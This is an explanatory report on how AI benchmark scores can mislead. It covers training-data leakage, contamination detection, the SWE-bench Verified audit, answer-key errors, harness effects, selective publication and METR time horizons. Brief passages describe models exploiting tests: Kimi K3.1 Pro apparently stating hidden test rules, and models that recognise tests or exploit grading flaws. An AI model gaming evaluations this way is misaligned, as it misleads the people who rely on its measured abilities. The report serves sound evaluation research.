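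Answers also spread through textbooks, forums and release notes. MMMU-Pro is a benchmark of university-level questions with pictures. Anthropic found that a large fraction of its images had entered Anthropic's training data through textbooks and homework sites, according to *Section 6*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A model trained on test questions can also pass them on when it generates training text for another model. Developers now often generate rewordings of existing material, so Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed models' training data to contain more semantic duplicates than Olmo 3's.

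When a benchmark is built from public code, its answers can enter training data before the benchmark is written. The tasks in SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, come from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects, and the fixes were already public. Training data that includes those projects may contain the answers even if the developer removed every copy of the benchmark.

### How leakage can look like progress

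A simple formula describes the effect on a score:

score = (1 − f)a + fm

where f is the leaked share of the test, a is the model's true ability (the success rate it would have without any leak) and m is its success rate on leaked items.

Suppose a model's true ability is 0.60 and it answers every leaked item correctly, so m = 1. If 5% of the test has leaked, the model scores 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.62. If 30% has leaked by the time an equally capable successor comes out, the successor scores 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.72. A chart would show a rise from 62% to 72% with no gain in ability. There are good reasons to expect this drifting error, since a benchmark's questions spread over time and training datasets keep growing.

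Subtracting true ability, a, from the score gives the inflation, f(m − a), which shrinks as models improve. If m is 1, a 30% leak adds 12 points to the score of a model with a true ability of 0.60 but only 1.5 points at 0.95. A leak of constant size can therefore make progress look smaller than it is. Between those two models, the score rises from 72% to 96.5%, a gain of 24.5 points, while true ability rises by 35 points.

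The formula assumes that leaked items are as hard as the others and that a leak helps only on the items that leaked, but neither assumption is quite true. For example, easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's data, and a model would have solved more of those even without the duplicates.

### Why leaks are hard to detect

Developers usually look for leaked test material by searching for long runs of words or characters that appear in both the test and the training data. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several such methods to the semantic duplicates they had found and counted how many each method would have removed.

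| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: 13-word overlap | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4: 50-character match | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

Outsiders cannot run these searches when a developer keeps its training data secret, so they test the model instead. Likelihood tests use the probability that a language model assigns to each token, which tends to be higher for text from its training data, but also for text that is merely simple or conventional. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 13 models with known training data. It measured how often each method gave a higher contamination score to a dataset from the training data than to an unseen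 one. The rate was 76% for a plain likelihood test and 79% and 90% for two refinements, compared with 50% for guessing.

Their own method, CoDeC, got it right 99.9% of the time. It measures how confidently the model predicts a test item, then measures again with another item from the same test placed before the first. The added item usually raises the model's confidence on an unfamiliar test by showing it what to expect. If the model has memorised the test, the added item helps little and can disrupt recall. The CoDeC score is the share of items on which confidence falls, and about 100 items are enough for a stable result.

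The CoDeC score does not measure the leaked share f. Zawalski and colleagues treat anything above 80% as a warning sign, but a very varied dataset that the model has not seen can score as high as 60%. Training on reworded versions of a test also raises the score, so CoDeC can detect some leaks that text overlap misses. However, it can't distinguish a leaked test from training on similar material. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which outsiders often cannot get for closed models.

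Recitation is much stronger evidence of a leak. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave base models (models that have only been pre-trained) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, reproducing 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, complete with the reference solutions and in one case a typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. A word-for-word match is hard to explain without a leak, but a model that recites nothing may still have trained on paraphrases, or on copies that it cannot reproduce.

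Researchers have less evidence to work with when they test closed models for leaked questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to guess missing answer options. All three succeeded more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. This suggests that they had seen some of the older questions, although patterns in how people write answer options can also help a model guess.

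### Experiments with deliberate leaks

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) directly measured how much a leak changes scores, which proof of a leak alone does not show. Singh created 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four plausible answers. The right answer depended on an invented fact that no model could work out. Singh trained two copies of each model, gave each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared the copies on the same task. Models scored about 25% without the fact, the same as chance, and 3.2 to 10.7 points higher with it, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gains.

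Those gains are modest given that training repeated each fact 64 times. Every task had leaked to one of the copies, so f was 1 and m was only 0.28 to 0.36. The sizes of the gains depend on how strongly Singh applied the extra training, so they are weak evidence of how much real benchmarks are inflated. They do show that m can be far below the value of 1 used in the worked example.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports results for a small Qwen model trained on about 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 clean examples. It still failed almost half of the questions after seeing all of them three times. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored higher than both, at 61.2%.

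Leaks can also raise scores on questions that did not leak. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or only semantic. Scores on TrueDetective, a test based on detective stories, did not improve. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to do well on MuSR without getting better at this kind of reasoning, and call this shallow generalisation.

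That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, barely above the 24% expected from guessing, so the test may be too hard for the model to show an improvement. The MBPP results, by contrast, look more like ordinary learning. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy on that benchmark by 7 to 9 points, and it also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate test, from 55% to 67%. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a programmer who has practised it isn't cheating. The finding that all MBPP problems have semantic duplicates is a better reason to doubt the benchmark as a test of new problems than as a test of basic Python.

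The same researchers also tried a more realistic dose of four semantic duplicates per leaked question in 10,000 training examples, which they estimated to be the natural rate for MBPP. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the MuSR questions that had not leaked than the same models trained on clean data. Even this dose is probably high, because duplicates of the 125 leaked questions made up 5% of the training examples, a very large share for one benchmark. For Olmo 3, more than half of the gap arose because the clean version got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

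### New twins for old tests

Researchers can estimate the inflation in an existing model's score by writing a new test that closely matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Annotators wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. The team matched the two sets on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new test was no harder and perhaps slightly easier.

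Some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the frontier models of the time showed little difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the best models had learned to reason well enough to solve new problems too, or that their developers had filtered the training data more carefully. Also, by the formula, a model with a true ability of 95% can gain at most 5 points even if the whole test has leaked, so GSM1k could not have revealed much inflation among the strongest models.

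Other researchers took the same approach to TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and called their new matching test a retro-holdout. Rewording the old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared results on original and reworded questions for 47 public models, mostly from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. The rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

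Leakage therefore made little difference to which of these models scored higher, but it can still distort trends. If leakage adds 5 points to every model's score one year and 10 points the next, each year's ranking is correct but the measured gain between the two years is 5 points too large. Rewording the test questions also fails to detect soft contamination. Xiao and Cheng's main test found no sign of contamination in models that had trained on the reworded questions, and only a comparison with newly written questions revealed it.

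Qin and colleagues corrected scores by marking every leaked item as wrong. Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among four base models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, while DeepSeek's and Tencent's models lost 1.5 and 1.3. This gives an upper bound on the effect of the leaks they found, because the models could have answered many of those questions anyway.

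For ERNIE on GSM8K, the upper bound of 74 points is far too high. It comes from giving no credit for the 80.1% of questions that had leaked, which lowers the score from 91.2% to 17.2%. But those 17.2 points came from the remaining 19.9% of questions, so ERNIE answered about 86% of them correctly. If the leaked questions were equally hard, the leak added about 5 points. The true figure could be higher, since some of the remaining questions may have leaked without the model reciting them.

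Chai, Zhe and Sakuma (2026) point out in *When Benchmarks Leak* that removing leaked questions changes the test. If easy questions leak more often, for example, the remaining questions are harder than the original set. Their method keeps every question but slightly alters the numbers that represent it inside the model, to steer the model away from a memorised answer. They report that this works with little damage to normal performance, but it requires access to the model's internals and a less contaminated model as a reference.

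### The SWE-bench Verified audit

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, then a standard measure of progress in AI coding. Each task gives a model a project's code and a bug report, and the model has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI had released this version in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500 that seemed fair. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the slow progress.

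OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The task counts here are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Finding | Share of audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on unstated details of the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
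| Tests check for features that the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious flaw found | 40.6% | 56 |

In one task, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the description, so correct fixes that used any other name failed. In another, the original fix dealt with three bugs and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.

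OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%.

Leakage raises scores in part by helping models get past these flaws, which otherwise lower scores. A model that remembers the original fix knows the detail that the description left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not ask for. While working on that task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced the parameter around version 4.1.

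OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for memorized material, with up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. This is convincing evidence that test material leaked into models from three companies. OpenAI's conclusion that improvements "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but it did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized, and the audit did not measure how many points the leaks added.

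Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, according to the online summary *Claude Mythos Preview*. It failed only about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 or so of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. It may have memorized the fixes, or learned enough about the projects to predict what the tests required. The score alone does not show which explanation is right.

### Lower scores on newer tests

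A model's score can drop on a newer test because the test is harder, so the size of the drop doesn't measure leakage alone. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified but 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro, the newer benchmark that OpenAI recommended in its place. Pro's designers set out to make its tasks longer and more realistic, so a model could easily do worse on it without any leak.

If the two tests were equally hard, Pro had no leaks and models solved every leaked task, the formula would imply that 59% of Verified had leaked to Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9% on Verified and 77.8% on Pro, it would imply 73%. Mythos Preview has a smaller gap between the tests than Opus 4.6 (16 points against 27) but a larger implied leak, so the gap is a poor measure of leakage even under assumptions that favour it.

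Pro also has flaws. OpenAI later audited its 731 public tasks, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% were broken. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. Frontier models' scores on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

The same objection applies to comparisons between MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MMLU-CF, a newer version designed to avoid contamination. The questions differ, so a lower score on MMLU-CF may reflect harder questions as well as leakage. GSM1k is more informative because its creators checked that people found the old and new problems about equally hard.

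Rewording a test can change its difficulty. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible ending to a passage, clean models (those not trained on the test) scored about 21 points lower on Xiao and Cheng's reworded questions than on the originals. The drop was as large as for models deliberately trained on the test. Without clean models for comparison, the researchers would have found contamination almost everywhere.

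Some recent evidence of overfitting to coding tests comes from Qin and colleagues, who ran two models on 89 familiar tasks and on modified versions from a benchmark called MaxxBench. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% on the modified tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The modifications may have made the tasks harder, so these drops are not a clean measure of overfitting.

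A different experiment in the same paper avoids the problem by looking at what the models wrote. While solving tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be rules from the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. An automated judge made these classifications, and a capable model may guess some of the rules, but task difficulty does not easily explain the increase.

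### Leaks with little effect

Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, in its training data. To test whether this inflated scores, its staff wrote altered versions of 100 questions. *Benchmark Contamination*, another summary of the Mythos system card, reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the altered versions, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the altered ones. Memorisation should have led to higher scores on the originals. With only 100 questions, though, chance could hide an inflation of a few points.

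For SWE-bench, Anthropic had Claude estimate the probability that each solution came from memory, then recalculated the scores under increasingly strict limits on suspicious solutions. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every setting, which makes simple copying an unlikely explanation for the lead. But the check relies on signs such as copied code and distinctive comments, so it could miss a model that remembered the idea behind a fix and wrote its own version. For MMMU-Pro, Anthropic could not write variants of equal difficulty and left the results out of the system card.

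Large leaks can have small effects because a model may not retain a question that appears only once among trillions of training tokens, and because a strong model may answer correctly without the leak. Xiao and Cheng's data illustrate the importance of repetition. Small Llama 2 models that went through a test's questions only once gained about 6 points on the original wording relative to the reworded version, compared with about 19 under the standard leakage condition.

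## What else can make a benchmark score misleading?

A benchmark score can be off by several points, and in bad cases by more than 30, even if none of the questions have leaked. Many tests have too few questions for a precise result, and some of their official answers are wrong. Scores also depend on the software and settings used with the model, and on which results the developer publishes.

### Too few questions

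Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample of all the questions its creators could have asked. A model may be lucky or unlucky with that sample. If every answer is either right or wrong, the typical size of this random error is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the model's score and n the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

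HumanEval has 164 programming problems. For a model that solves 90% of them, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/164), or 2.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is ±4.6 points. A score of 80% on a 500-question test has an interval of ±3.5 points. Halving an interval takes four times as many questions, which is expensive when experts have to write them.

The formula fails when a test is very small and the score is near 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. Tier 4 now has only 41 private problems, so that score corresponds to 40 correct answers. The formula would put the upper limit at 102%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 87% to 99.6%.

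Chance also affects the answers, because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs on an earlier version of Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a combined total of eight different problems, so only four were solved in both runs. Testers can reduce this part of the error by having the model answer each question several times. In an example Miller works through, with question difficulty spread evenly from trivial to impossible, four answers per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error). More repeats could never remove more than two-thirds of the original variance, since the rest comes from the choice of questions.

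A comparison between two models can be more precise than either score if both models answered the same questions. A harder or easier set of questions tends to move both scores in the same direction, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out of the difference. Suppose model A solves 80% of a 500-question test and model B solves 76%. Calculated from those two averages alone, the difference is 4 points with an interval of ±5.1, so B could easily be the better model. But suppose we also know that both models solved 350 of the questions, A alone solved 50 and B alone solved 30. The standard error of the difference is then √((0.16 − 0.04²)/500), where 0.16 is the share of questions that only one model solved. The interval shrinks to ±3.5 points, and A is probably better. This paired comparison requires results for each question, which tables of averages leave out.

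Related questions have the opposite effect and make the simple interval too narrow. MGSM consists of 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in one language will probably fail it in others, so the 2,500 answers contain less information than 2,500 unrelated ones would. For Anthropic models, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.62 points on MGSM when he grouped the translations of each problem, compared with 0.86 using the simple method. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error.

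Developers often ignore all this. According to *evalci* (2026), a model's score can change between two runs of the same test by more than the published gap between two models. Reported standard errors are typically 40% to 60% too small, according to work by Messing cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Measurement error can easily reverse a lead of two or three points, but it hardly matters when scores rise from 10% to 90%.

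### Wrong answers in the answer key

A larger test reduces sampling error but doesn't help if the official answers are wrong. If 10% of them are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 90%. Once models get every question with a correct official answer right, their scores stop rising and progress seems to have ended. A model can then score higher only by giving the same wrong answers as the key, which it may have memorised. Memorised fixes help in a similar way on the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

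Audits have found many errors in questions and answer keys, even in well-known tests. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), annotators rechecked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Some errors were simple slips. For one question, MMLU listed the answer as C, but the question's source gave B. Other questions lacked the context needed to answer them.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, has larger problems. Auditors confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong. Those two figures are consistent if about a quarter of the questions had such errors. The auditors revised more questions than that, perhaps because some needed only a better explanation.

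Graders make mistakes too. Many tests use a second language model to decide whether an answer matches the key. Researchers who cleaned up Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, had two AI judges grade the same answers. People then checked clean questions on which the judges disagreed, and found that the benchmark's original judge was wrong in 96.4% of these cases. The choice of judge changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

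### The FrontierMath revision

Epoch AI long underestimated the number of errors in FrontierMath. When it had experts review a random subsample a second time, they found errors in about 5% of problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, assumed to be cautious that 10% had errors, and judged that the models of the time probably couldn't solve a further 20%. In hindsight, many of the problems in that further 20% were probably faulty.

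Errors in problems like these are hard to find because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. In January 2026, Epoch AI's staff fixed a grading fault in one Tier 4 problem and a wording mistake in another, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. They then used AI to review the whole benchmark. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them.

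The audit's final count was higher, with errors in 42% of the original problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gave this figure when it announced a second version of FrontierMath on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that staff corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Scores rose for all models, but their ranking stayed similar.

Epoch AI puts the error rate of the original Tier 4 at 40%. A perfect mathematician would therefore have scored about 60% on it, and GPT-6 Astra could not have matched its September score of 97.6% without reproducing wrong answers. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. The corrections may not account for the whole increase. A score of 35% is about 17 of 48 problems, and if GPT-5.5 had also solved all 12 corrected ones, it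 would have solved 29 of the new version's 41, or 71%. Chance or different settings could explain the rest.

Plotting scores from both versions of FrontierMath on one chart creates a jump that has nothing to do with the models. The error is large, but it does not overturn the main conclusion about progress in mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares Fable 5's 88% with a score below 10% for Opus 4.5 in early 2026, presumably on the old version. Dividing the older score by 0.6 to allow for the faulty problems raises it to at most 17%, which still leaves a gain of more than 70 points.

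Leakage is a separate concern for Astra's result because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. But Anthropic doesn't have that access, and Fable 5 still solved most of Tier 4.

### Prompts, tools and settings

Testers running a benchmark must write a prompt, choose how long the model may reason and decide how many attempts to allow. The prompt now matters less than it used to on simple tests. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, varying the prompt and the amount of randomness in the output. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within sampling error for such a short test.

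The software around a model matters far more for tasks that involve tools. This software, called a scaffold or harness, passes information to the model and carries out its commands. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%.

The effect can be even larger. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. It scores models on how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the standard one, the model can keep only the notes it writes. The other uses the model developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

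| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Developer's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effect of one setting can depend heavily on another. The effort setting changes the score by as much as 45 points with the standard harness, but by only about 3 with the developer's features.

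OpenAI had already noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

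News reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first score used the developer's features and the second used the standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a 55-point improvement over Sol, but the other 37 points of the reported 92-point gap came from the change of harness.

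ARC Prize prefers a shared interface because it treats all developers' models alike, while OpenAI recommends the settings that its products use. The shared interface is better for comparing models, and the developer's features better show what a model can do in practice. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. A trend is misleading if its early points come from one harness and its late points from the other.

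Extra attempts raise scores too. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on a single attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol had had the same independent chance of solving every task on every attempt, it would have solved 96% within four. But it kept failing many of the same tasks, so nobody can calculate a four-attempt score from a one-attempt score alone.

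Outside testers also depend on the companies that host a model. Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers and found that some providers returned empty or cut-off answers, and others limited output more tightly than advertised. These faults affected newer models more than established ones, so they lower scores most just after a model's release, when the scores get the most attention. In Epoch AI's test of Gemini 3 Pro on the old Tier 4, three of the 48 problems were counted as wrong because requests kept failing, which could have lowered the model's score by up to 6 points.

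A text limit that didn't affect old models can lower the scores of new ones. Epoch AI raised the amount of text allowed per FrontierMath problem tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly reaching the limit. Keeping the old limit would have made progress look slower than it was. Leaving out problems can instead make scores too high. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical trouble. If the models would have failed the other 23, their published scores were about 5% too high in relative terms.

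### Choosing which results to publish

Developers decide which benchmarks appear in an announcement and which run of each one counts. OpenAI notes in small print that its scores for Astra are "the maximum at any effort". The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, because luck helps determine which one is highest. This made little difference on ARC-AGI-3, where the best score with the developer's features was 99.9% and the average across the six effort settings was 98.3%. OpenAI's table also includes tests on which Astra did worse than a rival, such as Humanity's Last Exam, where Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

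Developers seem rarely to exaggerate their scores outright. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with its independent runs and found that most matched closely. But that comparison only checks whether published scores are accurate, not which other tests or versions a developer tried and left out.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) provides evidence of that kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. According to the paper, Arena let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were key beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, and a model with a 100-point lead should beat its opponent about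 64% of the time. The researchers also entered several versions in the real Arena and found that this could give an advantage even when the versions were identical.

Part of such a gain may be deserved, because a developer that tests ten different versions and releases the best one is offering a better model, at least by the taste of Arena's voters. Only the part due to luck is measurement error, and it is probably much smaller than 100 points. With 3,000 votes per version against evenly matched opponents, each rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of ten identical versions would be rated about 10 points too high on average. New votes after release would gradually correct this error, provided the site did not count the old ones. Still, private testing favours developers that can try many versions, and it rewards them for tuning models to please voters.

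Models that recognise a test or exploit flaws in its grading can distort their scores as well.

Scores come out too low when the test setup fails to bring out what a model can do (weak elicitation), and too high because of selection and leakage. All three can affect the same score, so it can end up too high or too low. GPT-5.5's score of about 35% on the old Tier 4 was almost certainly too low, because faulty problems alone lowered it by far more than a leak was likely to raise it. A developer's best result from many runs on a leaked but otherwise sound test is probably too high.

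## How reliable are the indices used to chart AI capability over time?

The two most cited indices of AI capability, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), are much more reliable for measuring how fast models are improving than how capable any one model is. METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of a leading model of early 2026 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Errors in the human completion times could move every model's horizon by a factor of two or more, but in one recent reanalysis they changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

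### From human hours to a trend line

The time horizon is based on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, that a program can score as a success or a failure. METR's 2026 version has 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the method in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than the ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure.

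Each AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log<sub>2</sub> t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t hours. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It equals α for a one-hour task and falls by β each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance of success the log-odds are zero, so the time horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup> hours.

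Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks, which makes α about 1.39. If β is 0.6, its time horizon is 2<sup>2.3</sup>, or about 5 hours.

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not build in exponential growth. In the original paper, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors used this method to estimate the seven-month doubling time, and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes.

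The recent trend depends more on the choice of tasks than the longer trend does. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which left the estimated doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days but cut the estimate since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The 131-day estimate is only just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days.

### Why the intervals widened

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors admits having no idea, in a note for METR on its limits, whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For earlier models, the interval usually ran from about half the estimate to about twice it.

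The interval for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was even wider. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper bound is more than 12 times the lower.

METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random selection of tasks from its set, refits the curve and records how much the horizon changes. The result is stable when the set contains many tasks that the model solves about half the time and many that it usually fails. But the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A model with a 12-hour horizon solves most of those, so the curve has to extend beyond most of the data to reach 50%.

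In the worked example, the model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and has a horizon of 5 hours. If β were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the same success rate on one-hour tasks would imply a horizon of 11 hours. Only results on longer tasks can distinguish the two curves. The upper limit on the horizon is especially uncertain because there are too few long tasks to rule out a very high value, whereas success on many short tasks rules out a very low one.

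Even when models were weaker, few tasks had the most informative lengths. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 in the range that mattered most for the leading models of its time. If a model solved seven of them and those tasks alone determined the curve's position, solving two more would roughly double its horizon, with β at 0.6. In practice, the rest of the data dampens this effect, but a couple of lucky successes can still visibly change the horizon. Most of the 14 tasks involved cybersecurity or machine learning, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do. The post argues that horizons can therefore rise faster than ability at other work.

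METR also made a mistake with regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from becoming too steep. The penalty was too strong, which flattened the curves and lengthened the estimated horizons of models that solve most of the tasks. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The error is small compared with the interval for Opus 4.6, but it grows as models get stronger, so it also made the trend slightly too steep.

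Comparisons between models are more certain than these intervals suggest, because all the models attempt the same tasks. The intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap widely, yet Opus 4.6 is probably the better model. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, but she concluded that her January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 was much too low.

### How long do the tasks take people?

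METR fits its curve as if the human completion times were exact, though they are rough estimates. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the times by about 25%. METR also excludes failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But someone who gives up after six hours still shows that the task can take longer than that, so excluding such attempts may make tasks look too short.

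ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried these uncertainties through to the horizons and the doubling time.

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in human times | Horizon intervals 14% wider |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons 28% to 47% longer |
| Add a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons up to 2.3 times longer or shorter |
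| Any variation tested | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

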